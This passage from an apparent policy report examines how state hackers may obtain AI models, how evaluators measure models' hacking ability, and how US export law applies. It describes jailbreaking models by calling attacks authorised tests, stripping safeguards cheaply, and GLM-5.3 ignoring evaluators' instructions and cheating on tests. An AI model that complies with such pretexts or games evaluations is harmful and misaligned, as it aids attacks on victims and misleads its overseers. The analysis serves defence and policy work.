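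Nobody has yet published a case of a state hacking organisation buying access from such a reseller. Such a reseller would be an obvious choice for a small contractor such as i-Soon, because it is cheap and hides the buyer from the provider. Of the routes without a published state case, this is the one where a case is most likely to turn up.

The provider can end this kind of access by closing the reseller's accounts, and the rightful owner of a key can end it by cancelling the key. The owner may notice first, from an unexpected bill. But an investigator needs the reseller's records to identify the customer, and the reseller may be in a country that will not help.

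### A download of open weights

Kang Lee cites an August 2026 Bloomberg report in which the Taiwanese security firm TeamT5 described Chinese state-affiliated groups using DeepSeek and other open-weight models for reconnaissance and malware development. TeamT5's chief analyst called DeepSeek "relatively powerful with very low cyber guardrails". The groups more than doubled their volume of attacks after they began using the models, though the increase may also have had other causes, such as new orders or more staff.

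It is less clear whether these groups downloaded a model. DeepSeek publishes its weights but also runs a hosted service, and a hacker can use the same model either way. If the groups used the service, DeepSeek has logs of what they did and could shut them out, but no one could shut them out if they ran their own copies. The weights of Alibaba's Qwen model were also public, but the Russian malware that used it sent its requests through Hugging Face, which could have recorded or refused them.

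Network traffic can help show where the model was running. If an attacker's server sends regular requests to a known AI provider, that provider is hosting the model. If investigators have the whole server and find no such requests, a private copy is more likely, although the operators may have used a provider's model from another machine.

Downloading a model leaves little evidence of who took it. The hosting site may log an address and a time, but thousands of people download popular models. The House committees add that a user can strip a model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars in computing costs, a trivial sum for an intelligence service.

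China's military has sought models for a network with no internet connection, which suggests that it wants private copies. At least one state hacking organisation probably runs its own copy of an open model, since doing so is easy, but the published cases do not show this.

### A private installation supplied by a domestic developer

A developer can also install a model on a customer's own machines. This gives a military or intelligence unit the same secrecy as downloading one, and perhaps an unreleased model or technical help.

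Such arrangements are common in government. In mid-2025 the US Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The announcements revealed little about which units would use the models or for what. China publishes some military procurement notices, but outsiders would know even less about a secret contract.

The public evidence does not show that a Chinese developer has supplied a model to a hacking unit, so an official should record the allegations against Zhipu and DeepSeek as suspected transfers.

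Evidence from an attack is unlikely to show how the unit got the model. Even if the model has abilities that no public release has, the unit could have downloaded a public model and trained it further. Proof would have to come from records of the relationship between the developer and the unit, or from testimony from someone who took part.

A private supplier can work for intelligence and military agencies for years. In August 2026 the US Justice Department seized internet domains belonging to QTFY, the FBI's name for a hacking group that worked for a company in Nanjing. According to Kang Lee, the company's clients included the Ministry of State Security and the PLA, and the group had been active since May 2018, eight years before the United States took down its scanning platform. QTFY was not an AI developer, and human engineers built the platform.

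A foreign government has no direct means to stop a private installation once the developer and its own government both want it.

### A hacking tool built on someone else's model

Security testers have long used software that automates parts of an attack. Newer tools, many of them free to download, add a language model that chooses the next step. Google calls these tools agentic offensive frameworks. *ARTEX and Friends* (30 October 2026), by researchers at Google and its security subsidiary Mandiant, warned that attackers were using them for intrusions at machine speed.

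State hackers have used tools like these, but the clearest cases involve tools they built themselves. GTG-1002 wrote its own framework around Claude, and the Russian malware queried Qwen, so both depended on models built by others. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Google has seen both criminals and advanced persistent threats, a label usually reserved for state-backed groups, increasingly adopt AI, including frameworks that run several agents at once.

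#### The South Korean bank breaches

The best-documented attack with a ready-made tool began to come to light in South Korea on 30 September 2026. *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) reports that intruders exposed the data of at least 68,000 people at seven or more financial institutions. *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (Lee Hyo-jin, 2026) gives the number of affected customers as about 25,000 at Shinhan Bank, 119 at KB Kookmin Bank and 89 at Hana Bank. The exposed data included incomes, phone numbers and loan details.

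Investigators found traces of ARTEX, a Chinese-made testing tool that can scan for flaws and plan a path into a network. The American security company CrowdStrike then found the attacker's files in directories left open on the internet. According to its analysis, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026), ARTEX was running mainly on a DeepSeek model, v4.1-flash, which the attacker had probably reached through a reseller. The attack therefore combined a downloaded tool with resold access to a hosted model. Finding and closing the reseller's account could have interrupted it, even though nobody could take back the tool.

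The files also included records from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which led to headlines about Claude. Claude Code runs on the user's computer and sends requests to a model, which can be another company's. CrowdStrike found that the attacker had used it with Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and with Grok 4.6, an American model. The published analysis does not establish whether a Claude model was also used. An investigator should check the tool's settings for the model's name and the address that received the requests, because the program may have been using another company's model.

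No one has shown that a state was behind the attacks on South Korean banks. CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) calls the attacker unknown in its title. According to Stanciuc's *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools* (2026), the company suggested that the attacker might be a 26-year-old in Guangdong province but could not confirm it. The police were still considering whether one person or an organised group was responsible, according to Lee Hyo-jin's *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (2026).

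The accounts also disagree about motive. According to the Korea Times, CrowdStrike described an attacker who was possibly motivated by money, whereas Bot Mutiny, citing the news site BleepingComputer, says the files contained no specific plan to make money. The lack of such a plan would fit a person showing off as well as it fits espionage. Until somebody identifies a client or an employer, the breaches belong with attacks that are not state-sponsored. They show that a lone attacker with Chinese tools could plausibly carry out such breaches, and a state contractor could obtain the same tools.

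#### Other attacks and the spread of copies

An attack on Taiwan is closer to a case of state hacking. Kang Lee describes how the Israeli firm Dream traced an intrusion in early July 2026 to a tool assembled from two open-source frameworks. Over four days, up to eight agents mapped 21 government systems, broke into at least 85 accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. The attackers got past the model's safeguards by calling the work an authorised test, much as GTG-1002 had done. The press reported a suspected link to China. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed an intrusion by AI agents but did not attribute it, and Dream could not determine which model the tool used. Without the model's name, nobody could find out whether it had a host or ask that host for logs.

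In November Google described what it called the first fully automated cyberattack, carried out by Russian-speaking hackers using a system named exploit_agent. Several earlier attacks have also been called a "first" under slightly different definitions. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, notes that such tools give up stealth for speed and leave obvious traces. Victims may therefore notice this route before any AI company does. The hackers' language is not evidence that they worked for the Russian state.

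ARTEX's developer withdrew the tool on 8 October, the day after CrowdStrike published its findings, but too late to have much effect. YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026) reports that modified copies and a paid edition remained in use in late November. One copy contained a backdoor (hidden access for an outsider), so some people who downloaded ARTEX to attack others may have exposed their own systems.

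On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted critical infrastructure around the world since at least October. The warning makes it more urgent to trace the tools, but it does not by itself establish how the attackers obtained the models or how many of the attackers worked for states.

### Theft of weights

A thief who copies a closed model's weights gets everything that a download of open weights provides. Only the developer is likely to notice, through unusual access to its storage or a large transfer out of its network, and it can no longer stop the theft once the copy has left that network.

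There is still no publicly confirmed case of state-sponsored hackers stealing a frontier model's weights. Google (2026) said in February that it had not seen advanced persistent threats attack frontier models or generative AI products directly. It had often seen model extraction by private companies, which copy a model's abilities by querying it, without access to the weights. The lack of a confirmed theft is only modestly reassuring, because a skilled intruder might escape detection, and a developer that detected a theft would have commercial and security reasons not to disclose it.

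The nearest published attempt came from criminals. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking group, GTG-50020, that broke into a supplier's system for testing AI models and stole the supplier's API keys. It then attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. Its stated goal was access to an unreleased Claude model, but more than a dozen attempts to get it failed, and Anthropic says the group never entered Anthropic's own systems. If the group had succeeded, it might have been able only to use the model, not obtain its weights. But its choice of targets should concern anyone guarding a closed model, because it went first for outside companies that already had access.

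## Measuring how much hacking capability a model adds

Whether a route is worth closing depends on how much the model would help the hackers who receive it. There is no agreed score above which a model counts as dangerous. Laws that set a numerical limit have mostly based it on the computing power used to train the model, which is only loosely related to hacking skill. Evaluators at government institutes, AI companies and security firms instead give a model hacking tasks and compare its results with those of earlier models and human experts. They then judge whether it would let someone do serious harm that they could not do before.

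Until 2026, public tests were too easy to measure how much hacking capability a model adds. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Ho (2026) points out that near-maximum scores on older benchmarks hid differences between models. Anthropic found no public exploit benchmark hard enough to measure Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026, so its researchers had the model search for unknown flaws and write exploits for them. Such demonstrations can show that a model is dangerous, but they are a poor way to compare models. Evaluators now rely mainly on two harder kinds of test.

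### Building exploits for known flaws

ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. V8 runs code from every website a user visits, so a flaw in it can let a malicious page attack the visitor. According to the research group Epoch AI, all the flaws date from 2024 or later and already have patches, and the model attacks the ordinary release version of the engine with its defences switched on.

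The benchmark gives credit for progress up a ladder:

1. The model reaches the vulnerable code.
2. It makes the program crash.
3. It reads and writes memory that should be off limits.
4. It takes control of which instructions the program executes next.
5. It runs code of its own choosing, which evaluators call arbitrary code execution.

Only the last step in ExploitBench is a complete exploit. A model can earn a respectable score without reaching it, so the meaning of an ExploitBench figure depends on whether it covers all the steps or only the last one.

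A second benchmark, *ExploitGym*, covers 898 real flaws in V8 and other software. The model gets an input that triggers a flaw and must write a working exploit.

Both benchmarks leave out much of a real attack, since the model doesn't have to find the flaw, get the exploit to a victim or stay hidden afterwards. Chrome also runs V8 inside a sandbox, a second barrier that an attacker would usually have to break through. The ExploitBench flaws are public, so a model's training data may include discussions of some of them. Even so, exploits for known flaws are valuable to hackers, because many organisations take weeks or months to install a patch.

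### Crossing a simulated company network

The other kind of test, a cyber range, starts roughly where an exploit test ends, with the attacker already in one part of a simulated network and trying to reach the rest. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) use a range called "The Last Ones", which has about 20 machines in four separate parts. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model gets ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes).

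The range's designers built in a path to the end, which a real network may not have. The range also has no defenders or security software, and a model isn't penalized for setting off an alarm. These omissions matter a great deal for espionage, where an intruder may want to stay unnoticed for months. In March 2026 the UK's NCSC found that attacks by current models tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. A high score on the range is therefore good evidence that a model can cross a weakly defended network, but much weaker evidence for a closely watched one.

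Tests can also underestimate a model's hacking capability, because an intelligence service can pay for more attempts, write better software to direct the model, or train an open-weight model further on records of the service's own attacks. Failing a test is therefore weaker evidence of what a model can do than passing one.

### Kimi K3, July 2026

The two institutes tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 shortly before its weights became public. The table gives the main results from their joint assessment, UK AISI / CAISI (2026). Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model at the time.

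| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Strongest American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, score for the whole ladder | 24% | 32% | Well above Kimi K3 |
| ExploitBench, complete exploits | Not stated | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Network range, average step reached | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Network range, attempts completed | Not stated | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

Kimi K3's 32 per cent came entirely from partial progress. It never ran its own code in V8, so a hacker who wanted a finished browser exploit would have got little from it without expert help. It did better on the range, and the institutes concluded from its one complete run that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone gave it initial access. In March the NCSC had reported that no public model could complete its simulated company attack. By July four publicly released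 closed models and Kimi K3 had completed The Last Ones.

The institutes called the assessment preliminary. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run, so their estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability comes from ExploitBench alone and has a wide margin of error.

They also switched off the system-level safeguards on the American models so that refusals would not hide what those models could do. This allows a fair comparison of underlying ability, and it suits open-weight models particularly well because anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards. It is less fair as a comparison of what hackers can use. A state team with an ordinary account on an American service gets the model with its safeguards on, and may find it less useful than a weaker model that never refuses. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks during the tests.

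### GLM-5.3, August to October 2026

Zhipu released GLM-5.3 through its hosted service on 14 August and published the weights two weeks later. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities by having it practise in controlled environments. *Китайцы выложили в открытый доступ карманную фабрику цифрового оружия* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Zhipu kept the base model from GLM-5.2 and improved it through further training, and that its hacking skills grew faster than the company expected. An official who tracks only new base models, or the computing power spent on them, could miss this kind of improvement.

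By Zhipu's own figures, how GLM-5.3 compares with American models depends on the test. On CyberGym, which tests how well models find known flaws, it scored 84.5 per cent and beat Anthropic's Fable 5. On ExploitBench it scored 54.4 per cent, against 78.0 per cent for Anthropic's Mythos 5, as Baptista and Chen report for Reuters. The comparison models differ, but a buyer who saw only the CyberGym score would think GLM-5.3 had caught up with the best American models.

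In its assessment, published on 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. According to Antipov, CAISI placed it about four months behind the American frontier across a set of tests. CAISI again ran the American models with safeguards off, and some of the strongest were available only to selected users. Most hackers could not have used those models, so for them the practical gap was smaller than four months.

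Open-weight models have recently matched the hacking ability of closed models within months. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was similar in hacking ability to Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. If this gap holds, keeping a closed model from a hacking unit gives defenders roughly four to seven months before the unit can download something similar. That can be enough time to patch a lot of software, but a control that takes a year to draft would arrive too late.

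#### Anthropic's study

On 29 September, Anthropic published its own tests comparing GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). According to Antipov, GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview in 56. GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored close to zero.

A second, internal test used flaws from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that looks for bugs in open-source software. GLM-5.3 took full control of the program's execution in 4 per cent of runs and Mythos Preview in 6 per cent, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 failed on all 100 tasks.

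The researchers also tested GLM-5.3 without giving it a known flaw to start from. In one day of work on a popular browser, the model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into an attack that let a web page read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's developer. This trial tested the model's ability to find new flaws, which ExploitBench doesn't measure, but a single trial can't establish how often the model would succeed.

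Anthropic competes with Zhipu and restricts access to its strongest models, while Zhipu gives its weights away. Anthropic therefore has a commercial interest in persuading governments that free models like Zhipu's are dangerous. The study concludes that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests but failed against safeguarded Claude models. The Claude result deserves particular caution, since Anthropic was testing its own product and state hackers have repeatedly got help from weaker Claude models.

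The results on ability are easier to trust because CAISI and Japan's AI Safety Institute, which sell no rival models, found the same trend. The institute's evaluation, published on 30 October, found that GLM-5.3's ability to develop exploits was more than double that of the previous model, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

The security firm Irregular tested models on longer attacks. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an openly available model. This standard is generous because it counts a scenario as solved even if every other attempt failed.

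In separate tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored Irregular's instructions, a problem Pogorelec (2026) emphasises in the headline *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. Evaluators therefore must check how a model reached an answer before counting it as a success. Hackers would also have reason to worry, because an agent that ignores limits could attack the wrong machine or expose the operation.

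### Is 50 out of 410 different from 56 out of 410?

GLM-5.3 succeeded in 12.2 per cent of its ExploitBench attempts and Mythos Preview in 13.7 per cent, a difference of about 1.5 percentage points. A standard error indicates how far chance alone would typically move such a difference if someone repeated the test. If every attempt were independent of the others, it would be

√(0.122 × 0.878 / 410 + 0.137 × 0.863 / 410) ≈ 0.023,

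or about 2.3 percentage points. The observed difference is smaller than one standard error. The usual 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 3 points in GLM-5.3's favour to about 6 points in Mythos Preview's favour, so the test cannot show which model is better.

The attempts were not independent, however. With 410 attempts and 41 flaws, each model presumably had ten attempts at each flaw. If a flaw is easy for a model, most of the ten will succeed, and if it is hard, probably none will. A tenth attempt at the same flaw therefore adds much less information than a first attempt at a new one.

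In the most extreme case, all ten attempts at a flaw would have the same result. The 410 attempts would then provide only as much information as 41 independent ones, and the same formula would give a standard error of about 7.4 points. The uncertainty about how the models would compare on other flaws is probably between 2.3 and 7.4 points. Both models faced the same flaws, which reduces the error if they tended to succeed on the same ones. Calculating the uncertainty properly would require the results for each flaw.

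The study therefore supports the claim that the two models have similar ability at this task, but not that they are equal. The improvement over the previous generation is much clearer, because a model with a success rate near zero would be very unlikely to succeed 50 times by chance.

Comparisons between studies are riskier still. Anthropic had earlier reported that Mythos Preview achieved full code execution on 21 of the 41 flaws, which seems far better than its 13.7 per cent in the direct comparison. Both figures can be right, since a model that exploits 21 flaws at least once may still fail in most of its attempts. The studies may also have given the model different amounts of time or different tools. Comparing Mythos Preview's 21 flaws with GLM-5.3's 12.2 per cent would therefore suggest a large gap that the direct comparison does not support.

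### What a team of experts gains

All these scores describe what a model can do by itself. An official deciding whether to block a transfer needs to know what the recipient could do with the model but not without it.

A major state hacking unit already employs people who can write browser exploits. Seunghyun Lee, who co-wrote ExploitBench and has found more than 20 browser flaws, read Mythos Preview's attempts. He compared the model to a "fairly competent" browser security researcher, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits*. A unit that already has several such researchers would mainly gain the equivalent of more of them. It may also gain some skill, because Mythos Preview reproduced one flaw that human researchers had failed to reproduce for over a year.

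In the GTG-1002 example, a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing one to four hours of work by the model. At those rates, one reviewer could in principle keep between 6 and 120 such jobs going at once. The real number would be lower, because the operators also had to check the model's false claims, but even 6 jobs at once would let a small contractor attack many more organisations with the same staff. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that no single task holds back most state and criminal hacking. On this view, hackers benefit most from agents that help at many stages of an operation, and a test of one skill would miss that benefit.

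More capable models can make a successful attack cheaper. According to the NCSC's March 2026 figures, a full attempt at its simulated attack cost about £65. The best model at the time completed more than half of the attack, nearly six times as many steps as the best model eighteen months earlier. If an attempt at The Last Ones cost the same, each success would cost about £650 with a model that succeeded once in ten attempts and about £93 with one that succeeded seven times in ten.

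A human expert would need about 20 hours for that range. At the wages i-Soon paid its technical staff, that time would cost very roughly £130 to £210, so an unreliable model could cost a Chinese contractor more than its own employees. The bigger advantage for such a firm may be not having to find and train more experts. A Western contractor paying much higher wages would save money even with the less reliable model.

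**Speed.** One of Anthropic's researchers gave GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of the model, details of two known flaws, one of them in Chrome. In Antipov's account, the smaller model combined them into a reliable attack in eight hours, with about 20 minutes of human attention and an estimated $20.40 in usage fees. A state team could do this without a model, but far more of its targets will still be vulnerable if it finishes within a day of a patch.

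Woodward and Rogoyski observe that the AI-assisted campaigns seen so far exploited familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched systems and default passwords, and conclude that AI does not yet get attackers into systems where basic security is sound. A few weeks later, GLM-5.3 found previously unknown browser flaws, which weakens that conclusion because the flaws would have exposed even users with fully updated browsers. Basic security would still have protected most organisations against most of the attacks that investigators have described.

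### What a weak team gains, and what a threshold tracks

Anthropic reports that some of its engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find serious flaws overnight and had a complete, working exploit in the morning. The model might have saved an expert days or weeks, but these engineers probably could not have made the exploit at all without it.

Those engineers still had advantages over most amateurs. They understood software, worked at the company that built the model and did not need to hide from anyone. An amateur with a working exploit may not know whom to attack, how to stay hidden or what to do with stolen data.

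There is little evidence from real attacks. On 6 October, more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert observed that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). The next day CrowdStrike published its findings on the South Korean bank breaches, whose unidentified attacker had used GLM-5.3 alongside a DeepSeek model. Because private copies leave so little evidence, even an absence of public cases would be only weak reassurance about state use.

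A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or government applies stricter controls. A threshold based on what a model can do alone, such as finishing an exploit or moving through a whole network, mainly measures how much the model helps a weak team, because users of a model that passes no longer need that skill themselves.

An expert team can benefit from a model long before the model can complete an attack alone, because the team can do the steps at which the model fails. GTG-1002 ran its campaign in September 2025, six months before the NCSC reported that no public model could complete its simulated attack. A threshold set at completing the simulated attack would not have covered the model GTG-1002 used.

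Some thresholds are also meant to cover scale. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for dangerous capabilities, put a model in its "High" category for cybersecurity if the model removed bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. That definition is closer to what a state team gains from a model, but neither ExploitBench nor The Last Ones directly measures whether a model meets it.

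A better test for export decisions would give similar tasks to two groups of experts, one with the model and one without, on a network with active defenders. Evaluators could then compare how many targets each group reached, how many hours it needed and how often the defenders noticed. Until such results exist, officials should not clear a transfer to a known state hacking unit just because the model falls below a threshold for autonomous attacks. A more useful question for that recipient is whether the model does routine work reliably and cheaply enough to free the unit's experts for harder targets.

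## Testing a transfer against United States export law

A transfer can help a hacking unit a great deal and still be legal. To stop one under the EAR, an official has to show that the regulations cover the item and that some provision requires a licence for this recipient or this use. A licensing officer works through six questions:

1. Do the EAR cover the item, given where its makers produced it?
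2. Has someone published it?
3. Does it appear on the Commerce Control List?
4. Is the recipient on the Entity List?
5. Is the recipient or the use military, or part of military intelligence?
6. Is an American person or company giving support?

The control list, the Entity List and the end-use rules do not apply if the EAR do not cover the item or if someone has published it. The rule on American support can still apply, because it restricts what people do, regardless of the item's status.

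### Where the model comes from

American model weights remain subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) wherever they are held, so the owner of a copy on a server in Frankfurt needs to check the rules again before sending it on.

Foreign software is harder to classify. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* covers it if controlled American software makes up more than 25 per cent of its value, or more than 10 per cent if it is going to Iran, North Korea or one of the few other countries under the strictest controls. Only content that would itself need a licence for the destination counts towards the percentage. American weights that need no licence for China would therefore add nothing to the total, even if they made up most of a Chinese company's product. The foreign-direct-product rules separately cover some items that foreign companies make with particular American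 technology, or in plants that depend on it.

There is also some doubt about whether the EAR cover weights. The regulations apply to goods, software and technology, but not to information that doesn't meet the definition of technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that weights are probably technology. BIS took the same view in January 2025, when it put them in the technology part of the control list. A company that sent weights abroad on the theory that they are only numbers would be taking a serious risk.

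### Published weights

The EAR exclude technology and software made available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". eCFR's *Published*, the text of section 734.7, lists posting on a public website as one way to do this. An ordinary open-weight release therefore qualifies for the exclusion, regardless of the model's capabilities or who downloads it.

Developers sometimes make users apply for a download, or publish weights under a licence that limits what users may pass on. The regulation does not specify how restrictive such terms can be before the weights stop counting as published. A developer that gives a foreign customer a private copy a week before the public release exports an unpublished item. The regulation makes an allowance for material that authors send to reviewers, conference organisers and certain researchers in the hope of publishing it, but a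 commercial preview would not normally qualify.

The exclusion has two exceptions. Some encryption software remains under the EAR after publication, and so do files that let a computer-controlled machine make a firearm or its frame. The firearms exception is a useful precedent because BIS added it for one kind of dangerous file without changing the general exclusion. BIS could try the same for the weights of models with strong hacking abilities. But the Harvard Law Review essay links the exclusion to the constitutional protection of free speech, so a court challenge would be likely.

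### ECCN 4E091, the one entry for model weights

Only one entry on the control list, Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091, has ever covered model weights as such. It contained the AI Diffusion Rule's control on closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Open-weight models were exempt, as the law firm Akin Gump explained in *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion*. A companion provision extended the control to weights that companies produced abroad in data centres with advanced chips covered by the EAR. The provision also covered fine-tuned or compressed versions of those weights.

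Accounts differ on when the government rescinded this rule. According to GAO, it took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies had until 15 May to comply. The Harvard Law Review essay treats a Commerce Department press release of 13 May as the rescission. The law firm Pillsbury more accurately describes the release as the announcement of a planned rescission. BIS had said it would formalise the change in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, but it did not do so for eighteen months, and ECCN 4E091 stayed in the regulations throughout that time.

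The government announced the rescission of the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025 but did not carry it out until 19 November 2026. That day, BIS published *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) in the Federal Register, an interim rule that took effect immediately. It "formally rescinds" the regulations that implemented the AI Diffusion Rule and states that BIS never enforced them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the changes removed ECCN 4E091. GAO correctly found the AI Diffusion Rule still in effect when it examined the matter, but that finding is now out of date.

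The distinction matters to a compliance lead who reviews old transfers. A company that sent covered weights abroad between 15 May 2025 and 18 November 2026 without a licence or an exception broke a written requirement that the government had promised not to enforce.

No entry on the control list now specifically covers model weights. Unpublished American weights are most likely EAR99, so a company can send them to most countries, including China, without a licence unless the recipient, the use or an is-informed letter triggers a licence requirement. BIS could restore a control fairly quickly by using 0Y521, a temporary series of entries in the EAR for items that BIS has not yet permanently classified.

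### The older controls on intrusion software

Export officials began regulating hacking tools long before AI models could write exploits. In December 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about forty states that coordinate their export control lists, added entries related to "intrusion software". The United States and Russia belong to the group, but China does not.

Wassenaar defines intrusion software as software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a computer's protective measures. It must also extract or change data, or alter a program's normal path so that the program carries out outside instructions. The entries control the systems and software specially designed to generate, deliver or command intrusion software, along with the technology for developing it. They do not control exploits themselves, though many exploits fit the definition.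 The drafters were targeting companies that sold complete spying platforms to governments.

When BIS proposed an American version in May 2015, security researchers objected that they would need licences to warn foreign colleagues about flaws. The Wassenaar states narrowed the technology control in December 2017 to exempt vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response. BIS issued its rule in October 2021, brought it into force on 7 March 2022 and revised it that May. The software entry is ECCN 4D004, and the entry for development technology is 4E001.c.

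These items need a licence for every destination except Canada, but an exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports allows most ordinary trade without one. A company cannot use the exception to supply government end users in China or Russia, or if it knows or has reason to know that someone will use the item to break into systems without their owners' permission.

A general model almost certainly falls outside ECCN 4D004. Even if it writes excellent exploits, its developer did not specially design it for that purpose, and the EAR's definition of "specially designed" can exclude general-purpose software. The same reasoning probably applies to a general model whose developer gave it extra practice at finding flaws, as Zhipu did with GLM-5.3. A company that trained a version solely to produce exploits would have a much weaker argument.

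A hacking agent is more likely to need a licence. Software that makes a model write exploits, sends them to targets and then controls the compromised machines is close to what the drafters described. An agent that only scans for flaws probably does not fit that description. If an American company posted a hacking agent for free download, the agent would fall outside the EAR, but a company that sold one privately would need to check whether it needed a licence. The controls are therefore strictest for commercial products, although attackers have recently made good use of free ones.

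### The Entity List and its suspended extension

An exporter needs a licence to send a party on the Entity List any item specified in that party's entry, which often covers everything subject to the EAR. An American company would need a licence to send unpublished weights to Zhipu, even though the weights are not on the control list.

The listing does not stop Zhipu from publishing its models or American companies from downloading them. It also does not stop Zhipu from downloading published American models, because the EAR do not cover them.

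Listed companies can also buy through subsidiaries. On 30 September 2025 BIS published a rule that extended listings to any foreign company in which listed entities own 50 per cent or more, directly or indirectly. The rule adds their shares together, so if one listed company owned 30 per cent of a supplier and another owned 25 per cent, the supplier would need the same licences as they do.

The rule also covers indirect ownership. Suppose a listed company owns half of company B, and B owns half of company C. B is restricted because of its ownership, so its whole 50 per cent stake in C counts and C is restricted too, even though the listed company's economic interest in C is only 25 per cent.

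BIS suspended this rule for a year in November 2025, after a trade truce with China. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027. Until then, an exporter may treat a separate subsidiary as unlisted, but still needs a licence if it knows that the subsidiary will pass the item to its listed parent. Anyone signing a contract in December 2026 for deliveries in the new year should find out who owns the customer before signing.

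The rule would help less against hacking contractors than against large industrial groups. Private individuals often own the contractors, and an intelligence service that sets up a front company can put the company's shares in anyone's name.

### Military and intelligence users

The end-use rules depend on the exporter's "knowledge", which under the EAR includes awareness of a high probability that a circumstance exists or will occur. An exporter can have knowledge in this sense if it deliberately avoids finding out who its customer works for, but may not if a front company has deceived it.

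The strictest of these rules, section 744.22, requires a licence for any item under the EAR, even EAR99, if the exporter knows that it is intended for a "military-intelligence end user" in China, Russia or certain other countries. BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial. Section 744.21 covers military users more broadly, including national police, and section 744.22 refers exporters to it for intelligence agencies outside the armed services. For Russia and Belarus, section 744.21 applies to all items under the EAR, but for China, BIS limits it to goods, software and technology listed in a supplement. The supplement identifies items by their control-list numbers, so it does not include EAR99 weights.

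The table shows how these rules apply to unpublished American weights that are not on the control list, assuming the recipient is not on the Entity List and BIS has not sent an is-informed letter.

| Recipient | Rule | Items covered | Licence needed for the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese military intelligence | 744.22 | All under the EAR | Yes |
| China's Ministry of State Security | 744.21 | Those on the supplement | No |
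| China's Ministry of Public Security | 744.21 | Those on the supplement | No |
| Russia's GRU | 744.22 | All under the EAR | Yes |
| Russia's FSB and foreign intelligence service | 744.21 | All under the EAR | Yes |
| North Korea's Reconnaissance General Bureau | 744.22 | All under the EAR | Yes |

Section 744.22 does not cover the two Chinese ministries. This is a serious gap, because contractors such as i-Soon work mainly for the ministries' departments and bureaus. The section could have applied to only one contract in i-Soon's Chengdu records, the one with the PLA, and only if that client was an intelligence unit.

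It is less clear whether the rule covers the PLA's Cyberspace Force. The only Chinese body named in section 744.22 is the Intelligence Bureau of the Joint Staff Department, but the list for China is expressly incomplete. A bureau that collects signals intelligence should qualify as an intelligence organisation of the armed services. The definition mentions the army, navy, marines, air force and coast guard, and a supplier's lawyer might argue that a separate cyber force is none of these. Relying on that argument would be risky when the supplier could ask BIS instead.

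Section 744.22 also covers military-intelligence "end uses", but it ties them to building, running or repairing weapons and other military items. Breaking into a foreign ministry's email would not obviously count, so for hacking the user's identity matters much more than the use.

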